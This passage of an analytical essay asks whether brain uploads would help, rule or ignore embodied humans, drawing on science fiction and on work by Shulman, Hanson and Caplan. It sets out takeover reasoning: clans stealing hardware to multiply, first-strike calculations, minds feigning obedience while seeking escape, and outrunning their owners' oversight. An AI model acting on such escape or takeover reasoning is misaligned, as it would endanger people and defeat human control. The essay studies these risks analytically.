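Taylor's hero is an engineer named Bob, who becomes a program running a spacecraft. He builds more spacecraft and copies himself to run them, and in the early novels the copies rescue what remains of humanity. The Bobs are a copy-clan, so their kindness all comes from one man's character. The survivors accept the Bobs' help, but they have hardly anyone else to turn to, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they would choose if they were safe.

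In the Audible interview *How the Bobiverse Defined Dennis E. Taylor's Career*, Taylor explains that he wanted a hero who would stay out among the stars. He realised that if the man were a computer program, he could replicate himself and wouldn't have to worry about age or disease. This is also lucky for the survivors, because a man who wants to explore other solar systems doesn't need the land or food that they are short of.

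The copies don't stay the same, however. Taylor has each copying change Bob slightly, which he calls replicative drift, and experience changes the copies further. He tells Audible that one of them, Hal, for example, "got blown up twice". He also imagines a copy 24 generations later who thinks of himself as Bob with 300 years of experience, because his memory runs continuously back to the original. Such a copy could care much less about humans than Bob did and still believe he hadn't changed.

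By the fourth novel, *Heaven's River*, the copies are quarrelling about how to treat humanity and other biological species. A faction named Starfleet wants nothing to do with any of these species, according to the SelfAwarePatterns review *Heaven's River* (2023).

Drift by itself needn't make the average copy less kind. Suppose each copying moves a Bob's concern for humans up or down at random, by a typical amount *s*. After *n* copyings, the typical distance from the original is

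*s* × √*n*

For 24 copyings this is about 4.9*s*. About half of these copies would care more than Bob did and half would care less, some much less. The average would fall if the less caring copies replicated faster, for example because the others were busy evacuating people. But humans could be in trouble even if the average stayed the same, because a less caring faction would need only enough members to obstruct the others.

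Starfleet's members may care about humans as much as the other Bobs do. They take their name and their principle from *Star Trek*, in which the Prime Directive forbids space travellers to interfere with less advanced societies, partly for those societies' own good. A Bob could join because he respects humans and thinks they should run their own affairs. But for a colony waiting for a food shipment, his respect would have the same result as indifference. Respecting the colonists' choices would also mean asking them what they want, which a rule of complete isolation forbids.

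Taylor says he included the schism because the stories would run short of conflict if he kept the Bobs too good. So although the faction shows how copies of a kind man could split over whether to help humans, it isn't a forecast that they would.

### What the kind uploads have in common

The kind minds in these stories all have personal ties to humans. Erythrina has Pollack, and Yatima has Orlando and Liana. The tie is looser for the Bobs, who remember being human and start out helping a people they used to belong to. None of the stories shows a mind caring about embodied humans without having known any, which is what uploads would have to do once everyone they had known was dead. Taylor follows uploads and embodied humans furthest into the centuries after those deaths, and his uploads are the ones who start to argue for leaving.

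Vinge and Taylor also chose who would get the power. Vinge gives the network to Erythrina after destroying a rival who was close to taking it, and Taylor starts his clan from a decent man. Anyone relying on stories like these would need a way to make sure that such people came first. Egan depends less on any one person, but he has to assume a whole society that brings up new minds well.

The kind uploads also don't compete with humans for anything important, since the polises are underground and the Bobs are in space. Of the three writers, only Vinge shows what happens when such minds need something humans are using. During the last battle, three minds seize nearly all the world's computing power. Almost a billion people stare at blank screens, thousands of aircraft circle over airports that can't guide them down, and a depression follows. Pollack and Erythrina don't want to harm any of these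 people, and they help repair the damage afterwards. The ending avoids another such conflict by assuming that computers will improve until everyone can own as much computing power as the whole planet once had. That would prevent conflict only if the uploads' needs grew more slowly than the supply of computing power.

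## The argument that uploads would seize power over humans

Uploads could rule embodied humans only if they had both the power and a motive. In *True Names*, Pollack and Erythrina briefly have the power but give it up, and a spiteful upload on a sealed machine couldn't act on its motive. Whether uploads would have the power depends mostly on economics and on what computers can do, while whether they would have the motive depends on what people are like, so someone could well accept one claim and reject the other.

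### How one scanned person could become powerful

Suppose Daniel, a commercial lawyer, has himself scanned and rents a data centre to run on. If a copy of him earns more than its computers cost, he can use the profit to run another, and his clan of copies keeps growing until it runs out of profitable work or hardware. The 2026 memo puts the cost of running one emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. If Daniel bills $400 an hour, that cost has to fall by a factor of 50 to 200 before the first copy can pay for itself.

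Daniel can recruit copies of himself, while a human plotter has to recruit other people, any of whom may go to the police. Caspar Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects copies to trust one another more than other people do, and imagines an upload and 19 copies of her playing a donation game. Suppose each of the 20 can keep $100 or give it up, in which case each of the other 19 receives $20. Among strangers, a player who wants money does best by keeping hers, whatever the others do. But each copy knows that the rest are thinking almost exactly as she is, so she can expect them all to make the same choice and end up with $100 each if they keep the money or $380 each if they give it up. Some philosophers deny that this is a good reason to give, since her choice doesn't cause theirs. If copies do reason this way, they have a reason to trust one another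 that doesn't extend to embodied humans.

Daniel could also use his computers to think faster. According to Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), the hardware cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so a clan has to choose between numbers and speed:

number of copies × speed-up factor = total computing capacity ÷ capacity one copy needs at human speed

Hardware that runs 10,000 copies at human speed could instead run ten copies 1,000 times faster, and those ten would get through a year of planning in under nine hours. They would still need someone to carry out the plan, so a clan's early power would be over money, computers and people who work for pay. A guard at a power station owned by Daniel's company might never learn that he was working for an upload.

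All this assumes that the clan pays for its computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can essentially enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Theft would let a clan grow faster than its income allows, because each stolen machine could run another copy that steals more. If every copy captured enough hardware for one more copy each day, ten copies would become more than ten million in 20 days. Early on, there would be little to steal because few computers could run an emulation.

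### Copies that would die for their clan

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. At an Oxford seminar that January, he had compared such groups to social insects. A worker bee dies defending a hive of close relatives, whose interests overlap with its own. An upload's copies would share its memories and plans as well as such interests.

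The sacrifice would be part of ordinary work. People's output varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A clan could save a member's state when she was most productive, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on any job that takes less than about an hour. But enormous numbers of copies would have to accept deletion after an hour's work, and a copy who cared mainly about her own survival would try to escape.

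Some people might accept being deleted and replaced by a saved copy because they wouldn't regard it as death. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is the continuation of one's memories, intentions and character, and a copy made the night before has nearly all of them. To someone who agrees, being replaced by that copy is no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman acknowledges that the question was about a replacement, not a sibling copy who carries on while you are deleted.

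Others might think that deletion is death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments. Most soldiers go into battle with some hope of coming back, so they might not accept certain death. But a clan needs only one founder who would, and whoever assembles the clan can search for her.

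The founder would also have reason to make her copies care more about each other. Suppose Anna makes two copies and cares about both equally. If each copy cares only about itself, they may fight over money and computers, and Anna would get less of what she wants for them. She would therefore want each to care about the other as much as about itself, and could train them to do so.

Copies of a loyal person can still diverge as their experiences differ. Shulman proposes saving one version, testing it exhaustively with interviews, staged situations and direct inspection of its software, and running each copy only briefly before replacing it with a fresh one from the same file. He imagines an army, a civil service and a police force made up of billions of such copies, with perhaps one watcher for every other resident. At the 2026 memo's prices, watching a town of 10,000 people that way would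 cost at least $200 million an hour. But if computing became cheap enough, a ruler would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. A clan that had tested its soldiers on that order would know beforehand whether they would obey.

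The same uniformity is a weakness, because any flaw the tests miss in the saved version will be in every soldier. An argument or forged order that turns one soldier could also turn the entire army.

### Why such clans might win, and Hanson's doubts

Shulman expects competition to push wages down until an upload earns just enough to rent its hardware. Suppose the rent is $10 an hour, and an independent upload earns $10 while a member of a superorganism, working from its best state, earns $12. The superorganism can bid the rent up to $11, and the independent upload can no longer pay for the hardware it runs on. The superorganism can also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation from those that do best, and delete the rest. Because its members share its aims, they can limit how many copies they make of themselves without a court to enforce the limit.

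A government could ban all this, but other governments might not. Drawing on Hanson's work, Shulman considers the possibility that an emulation economy would double every few weeks. If two countries start out equal, and one doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four, the first will be about 20 times larger after a year. The slower country would then face heavy pressure to drop its ban, and could be conquered if it didn't.

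Shulman thinks the billions of copies in a superorganism could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarianism. They could also enforce treaties. Two rival states could send joint teams of inspectors, copied from both sides, into each other's territory, and regularly restore the inspectors to earlier saved versions so that they carried no secrets home. He advises selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations to be benevolent, since their values might become everybody's.

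Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is hard, especially in large groups, and that teams and firms do it better than nations. Genetic and cultural evolution have already made people good at belonging to loyal teams, so he suspects that making copies even more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. Copies assigned to different work would learn different things, and people may not know how to merge what they learned into one mind. A clan of copies that kept returning to a single saved version would therefore innovate less. Hanson also thinks contracts and property can provide most of the same coordination more easily. He allows that copies might coordinate on a somewhat larger scale than people do now, but sees no reason to expect a clan to take over the world.

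A reader commenting under his post objects that copies who all believe the individual comes first don't make a superorganism. Ten thousand copies of a selfish man agree completely about what matters, but each may want the last computer for himself. Shulman's argument therefore needs a founder whose copies would put the group ahead of themselves.

These objections count heavily against one clan ruling everyone, but less against a medium-sized clan ruling a population of embodied humans. A few hundred thousand loyal copies with their own hardware could be far too few to rule the world's other uploads but still strong enough to rule a country of embodied humans, if no other uploads defended the country.

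### Ambition

A powerful clan of uploads would still need a motive to seize power. Some people want to rule, and a faithful copy of such a person will want to as well; Dearnaley observes that Stalin, too, had human values. In *3. Uploading*, he rejects the idea that software could harmlessly satisfy a would-be dictator, even though virtual palaces and servants would be easy to provide. Dictators also want security, obedience, the admiration of their near-equals and comfortable lives for their relatives, some of whom would still have bodies. A simulated crowd wouldn't satisfy a dictator who wants his actual rivals to admit that he was right.

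Someone who seizes power may also be unable to give it back. Dearnaley argues that dictators basically never retire because they have made too many enemies. This is slightly overstated, since Augusto Pinochet left Chile's presidency in 1990 after losing a referendum. But he stayed on as head of the army until 1998, and British police arrested him in London later that year. An upload that took over to deal with one emergency could also find it unsafe to step down. Embodied dictators eventually die, and some regimes then soften, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin's death in 1953, but an upload with good backups might never die.

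Ambitious people could matter even if they are rare, because the largest clans could come from people with a high opinion of themselves. A vain person may want more than 10,000 copies of herself, while a modest one may find the idea of that many absurd. A clan founded by an ambitious man would be dangerous even if the experience of power didn't make its members worse.

Oesterheld, following Hanson, lists other selection effects. Most uploads would have the minds of people aged about 50, who support war less than young people do. But uploads on bare subsistence wages might adopt the values of poor farming societies, which are more comfortable with war and hierarchy. Oesterheld thinks such arguments should shift a probability by single percentage points at most.

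### Fear

Uploads with no wish to rule humans might still attack them because they expect to be attacked. Embodied humans would at first own the power stations, so they could switch the uploads off. The uploads could protect themselves by hiding backups and taking control of their own electricity. This would look to the humans much like preparation for a takeover, and they might switch the uploads off while they still could.

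A simple model shows how the structure of a clan could make this worse. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, and being attacked first be worth 0. Let *v* be what a side has left if it strikes first, and *p* the probability it assigns to an attack by the other side. Waiting is then worth 1 − *p*, so striking first looks better whenever

*p* > 1 − *v*

Shulman describes a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 percent of its own population to retaliation. For people who each care about staying alive, *v* is about 0.1, so they should attack only if they are more than 90 percent sure that the enemy is about to. A superorganism can replace its lost members by copying the survivors once it has rebuilt the hardware. If it counts the loss as only 5 percent of what it values, *v* is 0.95, and it should attack if it sees more than a 5 percent chance of being attacked.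 Its human neighbours can make the same calculation, which gives them more reason to expect an attack and to cut the superorganism's power first.

This calculation leaves out the people an attack would kill. Copies of a decent person would count those deaths as a terrible loss, which would lower *v* and make the copies more reluctant to attack. The fear argument is therefore strongest for uploads that already care little about their potential victims. Treaties and inspections could also lower *p*.

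The difference in speed between uploads and humans would make their fear of each other harder to manage. If a human government goes silent over a weekend, uploads running 1,000 times faster than humans have about five and a half years to wonder what it is planning. Human diplomats could hardly reassure them in time. Humans, in turn, could find that the uploads' attitude had changed completely between two phone calls.

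### Grievance

The third motive comes from how humans may treat uploads. Gizmodo raised the possibility that the law would not at first recognise a human emulation as a person. Its owner could then copy it, work it without pay and delete it. Dearnaley expects uploads to be as angry about slavery or second-class status as anyone else would be. Even uploads with legal rights would have reason to fear theft, because a stolen copy has no way to call for help. *The Age of Em* predicts that most uploads will fear mind-theft because it could lead to torture and slavery.

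Anger at one's owners doesn't always turn into a wish to rule them. Most enslaved people who rebelled wanted to be free. After Haiti won its independence in 1804, its leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists, partly because he feared France would return and restore slavery. The roughly four million people freed in the United States in the 1860s carried out no comparable massacre, although their former owners lived all around them. But uploads couldn't simply leave. A runaway upload needs a computer and electricity, and if humans own all of both, it can't be secure in its freedom without taking some of them.

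### Caplan's objection that owners would choose docile minds

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan gave a reason to think uploads would never rebel. Humans would decide which brains to copy, and self-interest would lead them to pick docile ones. Most people would feel little sympathy for an upload, so neither custom nor law would protect it. He thinks ignorance of what workers can do is the main thing that stops a selfish employer from treating them as slaves today. With uploads, the employer could run a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then threaten the other copies with horrible pain if they do less. Caplan therefore thinks humans are more likely to tyrannize uploads than the reverse, and that a large majority of uploads would probably be slaves in effect.

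Caplan doesn't find this troubling, because he thinks uploads wouldn't be conscious and humans would be "fabulously rich and safe". If he is right about consciousness, slavery wouldn't harm the uploads. But it would make their owners safer only if the uploads really were docile, and even an unconscious emulation might pretend to obey while looking for a way out, if the original person would have done so.

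Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that owners could supervise their uploads. If an owner checked once a day, ordinary workers might live through three or four years between checks, leaving him in the position of a shipowner a few centuries ago whose crew had just left on a very long voyage. Faster managers might work for millennia between checks. A company that waited for human approval would lose to one that gave its uploads more discretion, and McCluskey couldn't see what would stop uploads from founding their own companies and becoming rich before humans reacted. Owners would also want some uploads who could negotiate, take risks and overrule bad instructions, and extremely docile people are seldom good at these things.

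Even if every upload is as docile as Caplan expects, control of them can pass to someone else. Owners die, go bankrupt, sell their businesses and lose their passwords. A company might run a million copies of a woman who does whatever the person in charge tells her. If her docility isn't specific to one owner, a general who seizes the company gains a million obedient police officers. A thief who steals her file gets the same obedience, and so does an ambitious upload if the owner has made him her manager.

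An owner could try to prevent this by choosing uploads loyal only to him. They might then resist the general, but they would also resist an honest buyer, so companies that hoped to sell their uploads would prefer ones who obey anyone. Personal loyalty may also turn into grievance if the owner dies and his heirs treat the uploads badly.

Caplan's objection therefore weakens the grievance argument, but embodied humans would still not be safe. A human tyrant could rule through uploads, and his subjects would be no freer than under an upload.

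### Whether humans and uploads would form two sides

Fear of a war between two kinds of people predates most of the debate about uploads. In 2002 the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi called for an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic alteration. They were writing about genetic changes, not uploading, but they predicted that a new, altered species would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter. Ordinary humans might in turn see the new species as a threat and try to kill its members first.

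Nick Bostrom answered them in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He thought it unrealistic to expect two separate groups, since people would enhance themselves in different ways and to different degrees, and many would overlap with the unenhanced. He also pointed out that the tallest 90 percent of people could already band together and kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent. They don't, which suggests that a well-organised society can survive while containing many groups that could unite to destroy the rest.

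His reply works less well for uploads. Genetic enhancement comes in degrees, but a mind runs on either a brain or a computer, except in people partway through a gradual replacement. All uploads also need electricity and legal protection, and the members of a copy-clan are already united, whereas tall people have no such unity and no shared interest that sets them against short people. Still, the reply gives some reason to doubt that all uploads would act together. An uploaded nurse from Lagos may have more in common with her embodied sister than with 10,000 copies of a commercial lawyer.

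### What has to be true at once

To rule embodied humans, one clan would have to get well ahead of everyone else, including other uploads, and its copies would have to stay united while it did so. Their ambition, fear or anger would have to outweigh any sympathy they had for the people they would rule. The clan would also have to gain control of the power stations, factories and weapons that humans could use against it, or of the people who run them.

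If many different people upload at about the same time, the lead is the condition most likely to fail. In the 2010 proposal to upload 1,000 different people, the decent majority can restrain the few who would like to take over, because each of the few starts with only a thousandth of the hardware and thinks no faster than the rest. Embodied humans would be too slow to provide that protection themselves.

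To start at "about the same time" here, clans would have to start very close together. A lead of 15 weeks would hardly count as a head start in an ordinary industry, but if a clan's hardware doubles every three weeks, a clan that starts 15 weeks before the others is 32 times as large as each of them when they begin.

This is partly why Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, while slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years. A project that could afford three emulations if the method were ready today could afford 96 if it took another ten years. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. But hurrying could produce poorly understood emulations with faulty emotions,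 a risk described in the 2026 memo.

They also propose developing the technology in the open, so that no single group has it to itself. They tentatively favour this, but only if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. Otherwise, publishing the software could help people run minds on stolen machines.

Even a balance of power among many clans would protect embodied humans only if some of the clans took their side. Rivals can make agreements at the expense of people they exclude. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, European powers that deeply distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without including any African ruler.

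## Stories of uploads who rule or make war

In Ken Liu's linked stories, which begin with "The Gods Will Not Be Chained" (2014), companies upload gifted people as captive labour, and some escape and want revenge. Hannu Rajaniemi's uploaded rulers fight to abolish death, and the software people in qntm's novel *Ra* fight for matter to build with. In the film *Transcendence* (2014), nobody can tell what the upload wants.

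### Captive engineers in Ken Liu's stories

Maddie is a schoolgirl whose father, David, has died. *Day 520* (2025), a blog review of the first story, describes his laptop as all she has left of him. Emoji messages begin to appear on it, and she works out that her father is sending them. His employer, a chip company called Logorhythms, scanned his brain when he was dying and has kept him at work ever since. Caplan expected owners to choose docile minds, but Logorhythms chose David for his rare skill at chip design and had to take the rest of his character with it, along with his memories of his daughter.

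Other companies have done the same to other people. *Day 523* (2025), from the same blog, recounts how one of these uploads, Chanda, starts wars and tries to get nuclear codes in the second story, while David and another upload, Lowell, resist him. All three have good reason to be angry, so anger alone can't explain why only Chanda attacks the world. David still has Maddie and her mother, Ellen, to protect. Chanda's complaint also extends beyond his employer, because the people who die in his wars never owned an upload. He could have taken revenge on his employer by ruining it. Someone who attacks everybody must believe that humans in general are guilty, or that they would enslave him again if they could.

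AMC's animated series *Pantheon* is based on these stories, according to Writing Atlas' *Short stories by Ken Liu*. Chanda's employer abducts him and destroys his brain by scanning it while he is awake, which makes his hatred easier to understand. Uploads also fight spectacularly animated duels in a virtual world. *Day 523* calls the stories vaguer and more realistic, and describes the duels as a little "hokey" by comparison.

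The vaguer version is more useful for thinking about how embodied humans would experience such a war. They would see power cuts and missing bank balances rather than the fight itself, and they couldn't tell which upload had caused them. Suppose David shuts down a power grid to keep Chanda away from a missile base. Patients in a hospital on that grid would have good reason to think David was attacking them, and their government might try to delete him.

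The defenders also have the harder job. If David and Lowell have a 99 percent chance of stopping each of Chanda's attempts, and he makes 100 independent attempts, their chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. So two kind uploads for every hostile one may be too few.

The third story introduces Mist, whom *Day 525* (2025) describes as Maddie's cloud-born sister, a child of David and possibly of many others. Mist has never had a body, but she has inherited David's love for Maddie and Ellen. Liu lets affection for embodied people pass to a mind that was not made by scanning a brain. This love is for two particular people, though, so it doesn't show that Mist would care about strangers.

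Liu calls uploads gods in all three titles, but in the interview *Myths from the Machine, with Ken Liu*, he says that "even uploaded" we will not be gods. His uploads fit that view because, although they can wreck a country, they can also die, and they depend on the networks they are fighting over.

### The Sobornost and the war on death

Rajaniemi's *The Quantum Thief* (2010) and its two sequels take place centuries after people perfected uploading. *Review of The Quantum Thief* describes the Sobornost as a collective of uploaded minds. Its Founders rule the inner Solar System through billions of copies, according to Orion's Arm's *Book Review*. The novels' word for an uploaded mind, "gogol", recalls Nikolai Gogol, whose novel *Dead Souls* is about a man who buys up dead serfs.

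The Sobornost's project, the Great Common Task, gets its name from the nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov, who thought humanity should devote itself to making everyone immortal and using science to resurrect the dead. In the novels this means uploading everyone and never losing a mind again. Chen is the Founder most devoted to the project. *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy*, on the site Gwern.net, explains that Chen's defining memory is of livestreaming his father's assassination, after which he resolved that death would be the last enemy to be defeated.

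Chen's purpose is sincere, and most people would share some of it. But the Sobornost accepts only technologies whose products it can copy and keep forever, which the reviewer says means "enslaving minds forever to whoever runs them". In the first novel, mind thieves called gogol pirates kill a chocolate maker to steal his mind, which will never die again but will have to do whatever its new owner wants.

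Chen's best defence would be that asking for consent first takes time that dying people don't have. About 60 million people die every year, so if uploading would save them, spending even one year persuading people to agree would let 60 million die. Chen could also argue that scanning a person against her will is a lesser mistake than leaving her to die, because she can complain about it afterwards.

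This defence depends on whether people who object to being uploaded can act on their objection. If a woman who never wanted to be software can leave or end her life, she still has a choice, even though she was scanned before she was asked. The Sobornost gives her no such choice, because it exists to prevent losses like her death. Chen seems to care more that minds continue than whether they are glad to exist.

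A gentler Sobornost would still be a tyranny if it scanned everyone by force, even if it then gave them freedom and pleasant surroundings and let them die if they wished. Its subjects would have much less to complain about, though people who think a copy is somebody else would say it had killed them. Egan's Yatima also considers scanning the fleshers by force, but only because of a single disaster. Ordinary death is a permanent threat, so a ruler who may override people's choices until death is beaten can do so indefinitely.

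The Founders are also unlikely to change their minds. Because a thief can copy any password or key, they need another way to recognise their own copies. Rajaniemi gives each Founder a code made from memories of what he or she wants most, and a copy proves its identity with that code, so whoever wants what Chen wants counts as Chen. This solves the problem of copies drifting apart, which troubles the Bobs. But if a copy of Chen came to believe that gogols should be free to die, it would no longer count as Chen, and the regime would treat this reformer as an impostor.

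Only some of the rulers are trying to save anybody. The Founder Sumanguru wants enemies to destroy, and Joséphine Pellegrini wants her lost lover back. A gogol who accepted slavery for Chen's great purpose could end up working for either of them. Chen may not trust his own motives either. The factions are competing for a jewel that can rewrite the laws of physics but rejects anyone with unworthy ideals, and he is searching for a lost copy of his childhood self, made before the murder.

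The embodied people of Earth fare badly. The Sobornost keeps superintelligent programs called "dragons" locked up. These programs sacrifice every human value to growth, and one of them eventually destroys the planet. The factions feared such programs and had agreed to build everything from human-like minds or ordinary software instead, so the tyrants were also protecting their subjects from something worse. Rajaniemi ends the conflict by giving the factions separate universes.

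### *Ra* and the shortage of matter

In *Ra*, a novel by qntm, humans who lived as software had no spare universe, and they fought humans who lived in bodies over what to do with the matter of the Solar System. The novel is set in a later world that stands on the remains of theirs. Readers don't learn this until well into the book, which at first appears to be about physicists and engineers who study magic. *Ra (novel)* classes it as science fantasy. qntm is the pen name of Sam Hughes, a British author and software engineer who serialised the novel online from 2011 to 2014, revised it in 2018 and brought it out in print in 2021, according to Author Wars' *Ra*.

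Such a war doesn't require anyone to be wicked. Suppose ten billion uploads each need a tonne of hardware, 10¹³ kilograms in all, and their population keeps doubling. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so the number of doublings before their hardware weighs as much as the Earth is

log₂(6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹³) ≈ 39

If the population doubles every 20 years, that takes less than 800 years, and the uploads only have to keep having children or making copies. They may look at the ground an embodied human stands on and see a share of rock that could house more than 700 billion people.

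By the same arithmetic, the uploads would gain little from taking the Earth. If they had already used up every other planet, the Earth would add about one part in 446 to their supply, enough for just over three weeks of further growth. The same shortage would then force them to stop growing, so they could spare the Earth by stopping three weeks earlier.

Getting everyone to stop would be hard. A clan that ignored the limit would soon outnumber the clans that kept to it, and embodied humans would have to decide whether to trust a promise that would matter only centuries later. If they thought the uploads would break it, they might want to fight while the uploads were still few. Uploads confined to the Earth would run short of resources much sooner, because they would have no other planets to use first.

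In qntm's novel, the embodied side wins the war with about 200 survivors. They rebuild the Solar System, including a 1970s Earth with billions of inhabitants who know nothing about the war. The winners couldn't have asked these people for consent before creating them, but they could have told them the truth afterwards. Instead they keep it secret and keep control of the machinery behind magic. By the definition used here they are tyrants, though they are embodied and believe they are protecting humanity.

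Some of the characters also realise they can't tell whether they are living through the original events or a simulated repetition, so a man who would die to defend physical humanity against software could be software himself.

### Reading an upload's motives in *Transcendence*

In *Transcendence*, members of an anti-technology group shoot Will Caster, an artificial intelligence researcher, with a radioactive bullet. His wife, Evelyn, and their friend Max upload him before he dies. Once he reaches the internet, he makes a fortune and builds a data centre under a run-down desert town. He also develops microscopic machines that heal people, including a man blind since birth. But the machines connect the patients to Will, who can speak through them and move their bodies. The government and the group that shot him then work together to shut him down.

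Nearly everything Will does is what a kind upload would do and also what a patient tyrant would do. Either would want money, computers and grateful patients. Bayes' rule shows why watching him for longer doesn't settle the matter:

odds that he is kind, after an act = odds before it × (chance that a kind upload would do it ÷ chance that a tyrant would do it)

If a kind upload and a tyrant would be equally likely to heal a blind man, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the healing doesn't change the odds that the upload is kind. Healing a thousand patients wouldn't change the odds either, if both would be equally likely to do it.

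Will's past gives little help in deciding whether the upload is really him. Before the scan, Evelyn was the one who hoped to heal the planet, while Will was more interested in understanding how things worked. When the upload starts curing diseases and cleaning up the environment, it could be Will giving his wife what she always wanted, or a program doing the same because it needs her cooperation. When a former colleague asks the upload to prove that it is self-aware, it asks whether he can prove that he is.

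At the end, Evelyn comes to Will carrying a computer virus, and he takes it in knowing that it will destroy him. A tyrant who wanted to keep ruling would be very unlikely to do that, so his choice finally raises the odds that he is kind. But this evidence comes too late to be of much use, because the virus has destroyed both Will and the world's computer networks.

Observers would prefer a test of benevolence that the upload could survive. In *True Names*, Erythrina gives up nearly all of her power and lives, and Pollack learns more about her from this than from anything she could have said. In *Transcendence*, Will could have offered to disconnect his patients or to let the government control his power supply. But a tyrant who expected to recover his position later might make the same offer, so the sacrifice has to be large and hard to reverse. A kind upload may also hesitate to give that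 control to people who have already shot him.

Will could be kind and still be a tyrant. The patients wanted to see and to walk, and the film gives no sign that they understood he would be able to control them. Using someone's body without permission is ruling that person without consent. So the people who attack him may be right that he has to be stopped, even if they are wrong about his motives.

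### Embodied humans as the tyrants

The uploads in qntm's short story *Lena* (2021) are treated far worse than Chanda, and they threaten nobody. qntm wrote the story as an encyclopedia article from later this century. In 2031 researchers in New Mexico scan Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, and produce the first copy of a person faithful enough to run without crashing. He guards the copy for years, but then other people begin sharing it without his permission, and American courts rule that he has no right to control how they use it. His copies have since lived more than 152 billion subjective years, about two and a half billion times the 62 years he lived himself. Near the end of his life he calls the scan his greatest mistake and wishes he could delete all the copies.

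At any moment, between 6.5 and 10 million copies of Acevedo are running. They analyse businesses, drive vehicles and operate machines in warehouses and kitchens. Most uploads wake in confusion and then terror, but Acevedo had himself scanned before anyone understood the dangers, so he wakes cheerful and eager to hear which experiment he is in. He works best if his owners tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. An earlier date makes him suspicious of how good the simulation is, and a later one makes him ask about politics. If he learns that the original Acevedo is dead, he becomes withdrawn and reluctant to work, so they usually tell him the original is enjoying his retirement.

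Copies given menial jobs do worse work after 200 to 300 subjective hours and openly revolt within another 100. At the hundredfold speed-up that the story mentions, the revolt comes after three or four hours of outside time. The owner can then stop the copy and start a new one, who is cheerful and knows nothing of the revolt.

Acevedo's copies have a stronger grievance than Chanda but can't act on it, whereas Chanda remembers what his employer did to him and has reached a network. The danger from an enslaved upload may depend less on how badly its owners treat it than on whether it can keep its memories and escape.

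Owners can't remove the danger just by wiping memories, because memories are part of what makes a worker useful. As the decades pass, new copies of Acevedo understand less of the world they wake up in, and even their English and Spanish become dated. Some owners teach copies other languages, but this takes subjective years and leaves most of those copies exhausted or rebellious. A company will therefore have trouble getting an Acevedo who both trusts it and speaks Mandarin.

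The "White Christmas" episode of *Black Mirror* (2014) shows humans tyrannizing an upload in a private home. Greta, a wealthy woman, pays for a copy of herself to run her house. The copy believes that she is Greta and refuses to spend her existence making toast. Matt, who trains such copies for a living, speeds up her time so that she lives through three weeks with nothing to do while he waits a few seconds. When she still refuses, he puts her through six months of the same, after which she begs for work and makes the real Greta's toast the way Greta likes it.

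Greta is unkind to her copy even though they share a childhood and a character. This counts against the hope that uploads will be good to humans because they used to be human. But Greta can excuse herself by thinking that the copy is only a program. An upload who remembers having a body would find it much harder to believe that people with bodies feel nothing.

In the episode, speed also benefits the humans, because they control how fast the uploads run. A fast upload can plan for years while humans sleep, but only if it controls its own clock. At the end, police officers leave a copy of a murder suspect running over Christmas at a thousand years a minute. At that rate he lives through 1.44 million years in a day, alone in a cabin with the same song playing.

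A forum reader in *Lena by qntm (2021)* points out a weakness in the story: owners apparently have to put frightened uploads through a "cooperation protocol" every time they start one, when they could do it once and save the result. The reader concludes that "Lena" is a parable about slavery and labour rights, in which bland technical language hides torture. qntm later wrote an essay titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". The person who posted the essay to MetaFilter, in *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), remarked that the site's earlier discussion had been almost entirely about uploading. The story is therefore weak evidence about how companies would manage uploads. But a long history unrelated to software supports its claim that people will tolerate cruelty they don't have to see if it makes labour cheap.

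Someone who has read only Liu's second story will probably think of uploads as the threat, and after "Lena" the same reader may want the uploads to escape. Both reactions can be reasonable, because an upload can deserve sympathy and still endanger humans. Chanda's employer wronged him, which if anything would make him more dangerous with launch codes. But humans would own the computers at first, so uploads would probably be the earliest victims, and how humans treated them would affect what they wanted once they had some power. Outlawing mistreatment might not be enough to prevent it. In "Lena", several countries ban the use of Acevedo's copies, but millions of them are running anyway.

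## The argument that uploads would stop caring about humans

Chanda and the Founders of the Sobornost think about embodied humans a great deal. Other uploads might lose interest in them, an idea older than the electronic computer. People who expect indifference usually grant that an upload starts out with ordinary affections, but think its new circumstances would wear them down or leave them with no effect.

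### Bernal's human zoo

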